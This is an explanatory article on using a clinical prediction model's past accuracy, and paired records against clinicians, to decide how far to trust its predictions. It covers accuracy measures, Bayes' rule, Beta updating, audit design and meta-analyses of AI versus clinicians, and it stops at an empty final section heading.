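# Using a Model's Past Accuracy Against Clinicians to Decide How Far to Trust Its Predictions

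## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns a probability, an alert or a diagnosis. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), find blood clots on scans and judge whether a tumor is malignant. Many are black-box models, which means their users cannot follow or check how the program got from the data to the prediction. A clinician who doubts such a prediction may still be able to check the model's track record, which lists its past predictions and what turned out to be true. Sometimes there is also a record of how clinicians did on the same patients. How much these records should change the mind of a clinician who disagrees with the model is mostly a question of probability.

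Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, faced this problem when an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Leukemia can cause fever and abnormal white-cell counts without any infection, so her objection was reasonable. "I can't know why," she said of such alerts. Beebe understood the hospital's rules to require the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, so she drew the patient's blood, which carried some risk of infection. The test came back negative. The medical center replied that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

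One negative test is weak evidence about the next alert, so it doesn't show that the nurse is a better judge than the model. Even a good sepsis model will raise many false alarms if few of the patients it monitors have sepsis, and Beebe could be right about this patient but wrong about most of the alerts she distrusts. Only a longer record could show how often she is right.

Two physicians can explain their reasoning to each other and sometimes find a mistake that way, but an algorithm cannot justify its reasoning, as the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* points out. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital where a nurse passing on sepsis alerts faced demands to know why the algorithm had raised the alarm. The software had no explanation function, so nurses there began reviewing the patient's chart before passing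 on an alert so that they could defend it. This is sensible, but the reasons they found in the chart were their own and may have had nothing to do with the algorithm's output.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out the case for relying on a model's past performance instead of an explanation of its output. Physicians prescribe some drugs whose mechanism decades of research have not explained, because randomized trials have shown that they work. By the same reasoning, clinicians may use a model's output if the model has passed tests of the same standard. Holm thinks this argument falls short where patient and clinician must decide together. The dispute over explanation remains unresolved, but both sides need to be able to interpret a model's record.

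### Four measures of accuracy

Reading a record starts with a reference standard: the test, follow-up or expert panel whose answer evaluators take as the truth. Given one, they can count. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, do this for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. With a cut-off at 10% risk, the counts come out like this:

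| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged (risk under 10%) | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both depend on the cut-off, and a higher one would flag fewer women with benign tumors but miss more cancers. The 10% cut-off reflects a medical judgment that it is acceptable to perform up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a real cancer.

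A clinician at the bedside has a flag and wants to know the diagnosis, whereas both measures start from patients whose diagnosis is already known. Of the 578 women whom ADNEX flagged, 414 (72%) had cancer. This percentage is the positive predictive value, and it is this high in large part because nearly half the women in the data had cancer.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX did less well on this count. Adding up all its predicted risks gives an expected total of roughly 353 cancers, and there were 434, or 23% more. A clinician who took its percentages at face value would have been too relaxed about most of these women. (Totals can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may overstate high risks and understate low ones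 and still get the sum right. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want to see predicted risk plotted against observed frequency across the whole range.)

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with the disease get risks of 90% and 40%, and two without it get 60% and 10%. Pairing each patient who has the disease with each who doesn't gives four pairs. The model ranks three correctly and one wrongly (40% against 60%), so its AUC is 0.75. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

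A model can have an excellent AUC even if its probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But no woman's risk could then exceed 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% cut-off for advanced surgery.

### What "more accurate than clinicians" leaves out

Headlines tend to reduce all this to one comparison. In 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system MAI-DxO had reached 85.5% accuracy on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. A version of the study appeared in Science in October 2026, and this time the physicians could look things up.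 The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the scores as about 83% and 36%. The model's lead shrank from about 65 points to 47. The lead is still very large, and other differences between the two comparisons may account for part of the change, but a score for "physicians" clearly depends on which physicians are tested and what they may consult. These physicians were generalists, as Revell (2026) makes clear in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, and the cases were hard. The result doesn't show how the system would compare with a specialist in the disease concerned.

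The task matters at least as much. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess team found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care, including on actual emergency cases. In the small pilot study *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, physicians did better. When reading scans for cancer in the lymph nodes of the chest, they were right 76% of the time and the language models 57%. On whether the cancer had spread to distant organs, the scores were 80% and 77%, a gap that chance could explain. A comparison can therefore shift a lot between two questions about the same scans. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, so its numbers are no guide to what current systems can do.

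The result of a comparison also depends on the scoring rule. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of studies in oral and maxillofacial pathology, found that models often included the correct diagnosis in a list of three or five without ranking it first. Counting those answers as correct can change whether the model or the clinicians score higher. The claim that a model is "more accurate than clinicians" becomes usable once it specifies the task, the clinicians and what they had at hand, and the measure of accuracy.

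### Bayes' rule in odds form

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a model behaves in patients whose condition is known. Bayes' rule turns them into a probability for a patient whose condition is not. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. The rule is then a single multiplication:

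posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a patient has the condition before the new finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. For a flag from a model, this ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (one minus the specificity).

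The numbers in this example come from Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*. A commercial tool, cleared by US regulators, is designed to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on scans that patients had for other reasons. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%. If 3% of these patients at a hospital have a clot, how likely is a flagged patient to have one?

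The likelihood ratio is 0.94 / 0.05 = 18.8. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.031 by 18.8 gives posterior odds of 0.58. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, 0.58 / 1.58 = 37%. So almost two in three flags are false alarms, even though the tool is right about 95% of all patients. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 10,000 patients, 300 have a clot, and the tool flags 282 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,700, which is 485 people. So 282 of the 767 flags are correct, or 37%.

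The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of a clot from 3% to 37%. For an unflagged scan, the same calculation with a likelihood ratio of 0.06 / 0.95 lowers the probability to about 0.2%. But a hospital that bought the tool for its 95% accuracy might not realize that a program that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate there.

The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the prior. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have about as many patients with the disease as without it, mainly to keep the sample small. With the same tool at a prevalence of 50%, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 18.8, and a flag means a 95% probability of a clot. Beebe's negative test is weak evidence against the sepsis model for the same reason, since the model's false alarms might outnumber its true ones even if it worked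 as designed.

### The Beta distribution

The embolism example took sensitivity and specificity as known, but in practice evaluators estimate them from a limited number of cases. An estimate based on eight correct answers out of ten deserves less confidence than one based on 800 out of 1,000. The Beta distribution represents this difference by spreading belief over every possible value of an unknown proportion p, from 0 to 1. The height of its curve at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, where the positive numbers a and b set the curve's shape.

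With a = 1 and b = 1, both powers are zero and the curve is flat. Beta(1,1) therefore treats every value of p as equally plausible, and it is a common starting point for someone who claims to know nothing. Suppose p is the true share of cases a model gets right, and the model gets 8 right and 2 wrong. The probability of that run of results is p⁸(1 − p)². By Bayes' rule, the new curve is the old one multiplied by this expression. Because the old curve is flat, the new one is p⁸(1 − p)², which is the curve for Beta(9,3). In general, the update adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b.

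The mean of a Beta distribution is a / (a + b), here 9/12 = 0.75. This is slightly below the raw 80% because the flat prior acts like one success and one failure added to the data. The variance is ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.12. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.48 to 0.94. After ten cases, there is about a 97% probability that the model is right more often than not, but its accuracy is still very uncertain. If the eleventh case is a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(9,4) and the mean drops to 0.69. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the distribution would be Beta(81,21), with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

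The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and that the same p applies to all of them, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten cases. The flat prior is also a strange choice for a real product, since it makes 5% accuracy as plausible as 95%. The long history of research comparing clinical and statistical prediction gives grounds for a better prior.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

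Philosophers use the term peer disagreement for a dispute between two equally competent judges. *The Deception of Certainty* applies it to a physician and a model to examine how much weight the model's diagnosis deserves. Whether the two are peers has to be established from their past accuracy, and it is easy to use the wrong number. The model's average accuracy, how often it is right when it and the clinician disagree, and the probability that this patient has the condition are three different quantities.

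A hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) shows how the first two differ. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15, so the model's average accuracy is 92.5% and the clinician's is 90.5%. If each case has only two possible answers, condition present or absent, the model and clinician disagree in 140 cases, and the model is right in 80 of those, or 57%. The 92.5% comes mostly from cases that both got right, which are irrelevant when the two disagree.

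No one can work out the 57% from the two averages either. If the clinician had made 20 errors alone, the model had made none alone, and they had shared 75, both averages would be unchanged, but the model would have been right in every disagreement. When there are only two possible answers, a higher average does guarantee that the model was right in more than half of the recorded disagreements. How far above half depends on which cases each of them got wrong, so the record must include both answers for the same patients.

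Even the 57% is not the probability that a particular patient has the condition, because it combines patients whom only the model flagged with patients whom only the clinician suspected. Suppose that only the model flagged the patient in 100 of the 140 disagreements, and 45 of those patients had the condition. In the other 40, only the clinician suspected it, and 5 patients had it. The model would still be right 80 times (45 plus 35), but a patient like Beebe's, flagged by the model and doubted by the nurse, would have a 45% probability of the condition, and one whom only the clinician suspected would have a 12.5% probability. Counting only patients with leukemia might change the 45% again, if the record held enough of them to tell.

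Some disputes over an alert involve none of these. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital, refused to give intravenous fluids to a woman whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis. She had a dialysis catheter, and Hart feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. His objection would have been just as valid if she had certainly had sepsis. A physician intervened and ordered dopamine instead to raise her blood pressure.

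## Building a fair record of model and clinician on the same patients

A hospital's ordinary charts seldom contain what a paired record needs, because clinicians usually write down a diagnosis after the alert has appeared and nobody notes what they would have concluded without it. Amoei and colleagues, whose hypothetical 1,000-case audit came up earlier, propose that a hospital build the record itself before it adopts a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). In October 2026 they knew of no published audit that sorted the errors of unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases, so nobody has yet shown that the whole design works. Most of its steps are ordinary good practice in diagnostic research, though, and would suit a sepsis alert or a model that reads scans equally well.

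### The steps of the audit

The evaluators start by locking the model version, so that the vendor can't update it halfway through. With a language model, they need to lock the instructions and settings too. Studies cited by Amoei and colleagues found that such models can give different answers to the same input, and that their accuracy changes when the same clinical facts come in a different order. If the evaluators run each case three times, they have to decide beforehand which answer counts.

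They should also choose the model on different cases from those used in the comparison. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested four language models on 40 cases, selected one to represent them, and compared it with 42 orthopedic physicians on the same cases. If it was selected for its score, the comparison overstates its accuracy. For example, if four models each have a true accuracy of 60% and make their errors independently, the best of the four will score about 68% on average on 40 cases, by luck.

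The evaluators then include every eligible patient in order of arrival, because people who pick cases by hand tend to pick the interesting ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) list representative consecutive patients among the requirements for bringing a diagnostic model into practice. One study in *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* tested models only on 128 cases of oral lichen planus, an inflammatory disease of the mouth. It therefore could not estimate specificity, and a program that answered "oral lichen planus" to every photograph would have scored 100%.

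The number of patients the audit needs depends on the rarest outcome that matters. If about 1% of cases involve serious harm, the evaluators need about 1,000 cases to expect ten with serious harm. Amoei and colleagues treat this as the minimum for detecting a problem, but it is too few to measure one precisely, because the actual count could easily be six or fifteen.

For each patient, the model gets the same information as the clinician. The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before anyone reveals the model's answer. The orthopedic study followed this order. Its physicians diagnosed all 40 cases unaided, then saw the model's suggestions and answered again.

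It is hard to give a clinician and a model the same information. A nurse can see that a patient is gray and short of breath, while a sepsis model may have only the last set of vital signs. If the evaluators give both only the written chart, the test is even, but it measures how well the nurse reads charts. If they let her examine the patient, the result is closer to what the hospital wants to know, but part of any difference between her and the model will come from what she saw rather than how she reasoned. An audit could test a subset of patients both ways. At a minimum, the record should list what information the nurse and the model each had.

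The evaluators choose the reference standard before they see any results, along with a rule for partly correct answers. Whoever does the scoring shouldn't know which answer came from the model. Each case then goes into one of four cells:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Shared success | Clinician-only error |
| Model wrong | Model-only error | Shared error |

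Amoei and colleagues describe errors made only by the clinician as "rescue potential", since the model might have corrected them. Errors made only by the model carry what they call substitution risk, the risk that a clinician defers to the model and replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Shared errors are the easiest to overlook because the model and clinician usually agree, so nobody has a reason to check again. These errors are probably also more common than they would be by chance. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, probably because some inputs were hard for all of them. The same seems to be true in mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are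 also difficult for AI. Zöller and colleagues (2025) found some evidence to the contrary when they gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 written cases. The physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other.

The hospital should count the cases in each cell separately for different kinds of patients, since an error made by both model and clinician matters more for a heart attack than for a cold. It should also set its thresholds for adopting the model before the audit starts. A favorable result shows only what the model could add, because a clinician may still reject the model's correct answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore want the hospital to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

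### Choosing the clinicians

The useful comparison is between the model and whoever would otherwise make the decision. For a sepsis alert on an oncology ward, that means the ward's nurses and the physicians they call, working an ordinary shift with their usual resources. Comparing the alert with professors of infectious disease wouldn't help the ward, because they don't make these decisions there.

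*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* recruited two groups to work under the same conditions as an AI agent called MIRA. The first was four board-certified physicians at a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years of practice. The second was a mixed group of six, including four residents, one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam. Because an average over all ten would describe neither group, reporting their results separately lets a hospital use those from the group that resembles its own staff.

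Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system introduced earlier, shows how much depends on this choice. The system makes language models act as a panel of physicians who ask questions, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. The Science version used two sets of simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

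| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| The same, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians gained 14 points when they could use references, and the model's lead fell to 33 points on more typical cases. The lead was large under every condition the study tried.

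All these figures are averages over physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) also reports the best individual score, 41%, about twice the average of 20%. Some of that gap is luck. Each of the 21 physicians completed about 36 cases, and if all of them had a true accuracy of 20%, the top score would still be about 33%. A hospital that wants to compare a model with its best clinician should therefore first identify that clinician using a separate set of cases.

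The physicians in the study worked alone and "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases" (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). A generalist would normally refer these patients to a specialist, so the study measured something that generalists rarely have to do alone. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. For a rural clinic with no specialist within reach, the individual may well be the right comparison.

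As in the hypothetical audit, the averages also don't determine the counts in the four cells. If the model's 83% and the physicians' 36% came from the same 100 cases, the physicians could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the 17 cases the model got wrong. So the model could account for anywhere from 79% to 100% of the cases that exactly one side got right.

### What simulated cases can show

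The complex cases are real ones with a published final diagnosis. In Nori and colleagues' method, the physician or the AI system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case and releases a finding only when asked for it. Another language model, the judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

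This setup avoids several problems with hospital records. Every case has a known answer, MAI-DxO and the generalists start from the same summary, and neither sees the other's conclusion. A wrong diagnosis can't change what happened to the patient. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO solves difficult diagnostic puzzles better than generalists working alone.

It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the complex cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. A system that is quick to suspect rare diseases could do very well on these cases and still send hundreds of healthy people for biopsies. Without the false positive rate, a reader can't calculate the likelihood ratio for a positive answer, which is needed to find the probability that the answer is correct, as in the embolism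 example. The emergency cases are more typical, but they are still simulations, and neither set shows how patients fared after treatment.

The simulator can also affect the scores. At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for tests that the published case didn't mention, which hinted that the request was off track. Nori and colleagues changed it to return invented but plausible results instead. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. This suggests that hints are not a big problem, but a score that rests partly on invented test results is still an imperfect guide to performance in practice. Li, Li and Li (2026) make a similar point in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* about another benchmark, built from 957 case reports, where the simulator's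 replies and the rules of the exercise, as well as the model itself, affect when the model stops asking for tests.

The lead was smaller in a study of emergency-room diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The model, physicians and scoring all differed from those in Microsoft's study, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two leads comes from simulation. Microsoft's next study may help. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, which is close to the paired record described above.

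### Patients whom nobody tested

Outside a simulation, a hospital often learns whether a prediction was right only for patients who received tests or treatment. For example, a pathologist can examine a tumor only if a surgeon has removed it. This problem, called selective labels, can make a mediocre model look good.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them have a certain condition. The model flags 60 of the 100, along with 90 of the 900 who don't have it. Clinicians suspect the condition in 50 patients the model didn't flag, and 10 of these have it. The hospital tests all 200 patients whom the model flagged or clinicians suspected, and finds 70 cases. It doesn't test the other 800 and records them all as healthy, although 30 of them have the condition.

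| | True figure | Figure in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 70 |
| Model's sensitivity | 60% | 86% |
| Model's overall accuracy | 87% | 90% |
| Patients with the condition whom both sides missed | 30 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying because all 30 of those patients are shared errors that the record counts as shared successes. The data on disagreements are still reliable, since the hospital tested every patient on whom the model and clinician disagreed. If it had tested only the patients the model flagged, those data would be unreliable too, and the model's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

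Leaving the 800 untested patients out of the record doesn't solve the problem. The sensitivity stays at 60 out of 70, and the specificity drops to 40 out of 130, or 31%, when the true figure is 90%.

Readers can check a record for uneven testing by comparing how often the hospital tested flagged and unflagged patients. Here it tested all of the flagged patients and 6% of the others. The best remedy is to test a random sample of the patients whom the model didn't flag and the clinicians didn't suspect. Testing 100 of these 800 patients would turn up about four cases, which suggests around 30 in the whole group. Even with a wide margin of error (roughly 9 to 79 cases), the model's sensitivity would be between 40% and 76%, well below the 86% in the record. If the test is too invasive for people who seem healthy, the evaluators can follow them for some months and count later diagnoses.

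### Clinicians who help set the reference standard

*Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* (Biagioli, Lanzilao and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that read a common blood test. The test plots the proteins in a blood sample as a curve, and a specialist looks for a spike caused by an abnormal antibody, which can be a sign of blood cancer. Small spikes are easy to miss. In some studies, developers scored their models against specialists' readings, and in others they used separate laboratory tests, such as immunofixation.

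The choice of reference standard can reverse the result. Suppose 100 samples contain the abnormal protein. Specialists find it in 80, and the model finds it in 75 of those 80 and in 15 of the 20 that the specialists missed. If immunofixation is the reference standard, the model finds 90% and the specialists find 80%. If the specialists' own reading is the standard, they score 100% by definition, while the model scores 94% and its 15 extra detections count as false alarms.

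The same thing can happen less visibly when the standard comes from hospital records. The MIRA study compared the agent's choices with a database of past admissions, including the tests, procedures and drugs each patient received. Under strict matching, an agent that ordered a better test than the original physicians did would lose points for it.

In a record with this flaw, clinicians tend to appear almost never wrong, and the cell for clinician-only errors tends to be nearly empty. Evaluators can check for the flaw by rescoring some cases with an independent test or a panel that excludes the clinicians being compared.

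The standard can also favor the model. In the 2025 version of the MAI-DxO study, the judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the same model that powered the best version of the system it was grading. Nori and colleagues had Microsoft's own physicians independently grade 112 of the diagnoses. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. This check found little sign of favoritism, though it would have been more convincing with outside physicians.

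### Answers that are not independent

When a clinician and a model work together, either can copy the other. Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which physicians and a language model worked on diagnoses together, and afterwards analyzed a sample of 58 cases. Amoei and colleagues report that the model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

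The sample is small, and the researchers did the analysis after the trial, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size. It may be reasonable for an assistant to include the clinician's ideas in its own list, but such a list is worth very little as an independent second opinion. If a model copies the clinician in half the cases, about half of the disagreements disappear from the record, and every mistake the clinician made in the copied cases becomes a shared error. The model's accuracy also moves toward the clinician's, so a good model looks worse than it is and a poor one looks better.

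Even when evaluators withhold the clinician's diagnosis from a model, other data can reveal it. An order for blood cultures, for example, usually means that a clinician already suspects an infection. A sepsis model that relies on such orders is partly predicting what the clinician thinks. To find out how much, evaluators can rerun the model on the same patients using only data from before the clinician acted. If its accuracy drops sharply, its recorded accuracy depended partly on the clinician's work.

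### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome that evaluators later use to score it. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die. With full treatment, 60 of them would die and 40 would live. Their physicians believe the model and withdraw life support from half the patients, including 20 who would have lived. Now 80 die, and the model appears to have been right 80% of the time, when it would have been right 60% of the time had every patient received full treatment. The prediction was self-fulfilling for those 20 patients, and the record doesn't distinguish their deaths from the other 60.

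Useful warnings have the opposite problem, because an alert looks less accurate the more patients it helps. If an alert correctly identifies 100 patients who are about to deteriorate and early antibiotics prevent this in 40 of them, the record will show those 40 as false alarms.

One warning sign is a change in accuracy after clinicians begin to see the predictions, although a change in the patients could also cause this. Another is that outcomes among flagged patients depend heavily on whether staff acted on the flag, but this is ambiguous too, since staff tend to act on flags for patients who already look sicker. The cleaner solution is to run the model in silent mode, where nobody treating the patients can see its predictions. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to demand the right to do this in their vendor contracts.

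Silent mode doesn't remove the effect of the clinicians' own predictions. A physician who thinks a patient is beyond help may limit treatment, and the patient's death will then count as a correct judgment. This gives clinicians an advantage over the silent model in a paired record of prognosis. Diagnosis is less affected, because nothing done after a scan can change whether a blood clot was there at the time. For prognosis, the evaluators should record every decision to limit treatment, with its date and reason, and check whether the comparison changes when they leave those patients out. Leaving them out also skews the record, since they are usually among the sickest, so the evaluators should report the results with and without them.

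## Choosing a starting estimate before local data

A hospital that has just bought a sepsis model has no paired record of its own, and building one takes months. Until then, it can base a prior on how similar models have performed elsewhere, then update it with its own cases. The prior can vary greatly depending on which models count as similar, so the hospital should choose its comparison group and record its reasons before it sees any local results.

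### Formulas against clinicians since 1928

Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgment for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in a book, there were about 20 such studies, and the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts in all of them.

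Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the much larger literature that followed in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They defined mechanical prediction as any rule that always gives the same answer from the same data. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical judgment. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

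In one version of this analysis, reported by Grove and Meehl, 64 of 136 studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the clinician. A difference such as 60% versus 50% correct was enough to count as favoring one side. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they don't help predict where clinicians will do better. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

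A reader could turn these counts into a prior, with a 47% chance that a new model is clearly better than clinicians, a 47% chance that the two are about even and a 6% chance that it is clearly worse. This prior would be weak for a model that reads scans or monitors vital signs today. The mechanical methods ranged from a cut-off on a single measurement to early AI programs, and the tasks included predicting bankruptcies and success in job training. Some of the human judges had no experience of the task. The mechanical methods mostly used facts a person had already recorded, so the studies tested how well people combine known facts. A modern model may work from the raw image, where it could pick up details that clinicians miss or rely on something irrelevant.

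The old studies are more useful as evidence about clinicians. Grove and Meehl found that training and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did relative to the formula, so long experience alone is not a strong reason to expect a clinician to beat a model.

### Recent comparisons, direct and indirect

Newer reviews cover systems closer to the ones that hospitals buy. *Meta-Analysis on Comparison of Diagnostic Accuracy Between Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Professionals* (2026) pools 32 studies, most of which gave AI and clinicians the same cases. An odds ratio above 1 favors the AI:

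| Clinicians compared with AI | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General clinicians | 81% | 71% | 1.51 (1.17 to 1.96) |
| Clinicians still in specialist training | 95% | 82% | 3.34 (1.13 to 9.86) |
| Specialists | 91% | 86% | 0.72 (0.25 to 2.07) |

In the last row, the percentages favor the AI, but the odds ratio leans toward the specialists. The two measures can disagree because only the odds ratio compares the two sides within each study before averaging. The interval is wide enough for either side to be well ahead. Some of the systems, such as GPT-3, are long out of date. Skin cancer research shows a similar pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ of a review of 19 studies, reports that AI did better than general clinicians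 and non-expert dermatologists and about as well as experts.

Reviewers can compare AI with clinicians by collecting studies in which both judged the same patients, or by averaging all the results for each separately and comparing the two averages. The second method includes more studies, but the AI and the clinicians are tested on different patients. Suppose AI and clinicians are equally accurate, each right in 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If the AI studies used easy cases and the clinician studies used hard ones, the AI would appear to be 20 percentage points better.

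*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only prospective studies, which assess patients as they come in instead of going back to stored images. Of the 11 studies included, nine had results for dermatologists and five had results for AI alone. On average, the AI had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, almost identical to the dermatologists' 78.6% and 75.3%. But four of the ten AI results in these averages came from a single product, which one study tested in two versions at two clinics.

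Three of the studies, led by MacLellan, Winkler and Menzies, compared the two sides head to head. Two of them tested two algorithms each.

| Study | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, AI | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan | 88% and 83% | 97% | 79% and 75% | 29% |
| Winkler | 82% | 84% | 89% | 72% |
| Menzies | 51% (one algorithm) | 62% | 94% and 98% | 86% |

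In these comparisons the AI raised fewer false alarms but missed somewhat more melanomas, a difference that doesn't show in the overall averages. The size of the difference is uncertain. Winkler's study had only 38 melanomas, and the dermatologists found one more than the AI did. MacLellan's study counted every recommendation to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma, which made the dermatologists' specificity look worse than it was. Even so, a clinic about to adopt such a tool should base its starting estimate on the head-to-head results, which give it some reason to be careful when a dermatologist suspects melanoma and the AI doesn't.

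The evidence on digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a nearly three-dimensional image, is mostly indirect. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies, 12 of them retrospective. The AI had an AUC of 0.89 across 8 sets of patients, and the radiologists had 0.88 across 14. On these figures, a flag from a radiologist is stronger evidence of cancer than a flag from the AI, even though the AUCs are nearly equal. The AI's sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 74%, for a likelihood ratio of 3.4. The radiologists' figures were 83% and 86%, for a ratio of 5.9. Where 26% of the women have cancer, as in the typical study here, the chance of cancer is 54% after a flag from the AI and 67% after a flag from a radiologist. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because the AI and the radiologists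 were assessed on different sets of patients.

Lyu and colleagues compare their result with a 2023 review that covered about a third as many studies. In that review, the AI scored 0.90 and radiologists 0.79, so the AI appeared clearly better. In the newer review, the AI's figure was almost the same, but the radiologists' figure was 0.09 higher. The AI's earlier lead may have depended largely on which radiologists and patients happened to be in a small number of studies.

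### A prior for a new sepsis model

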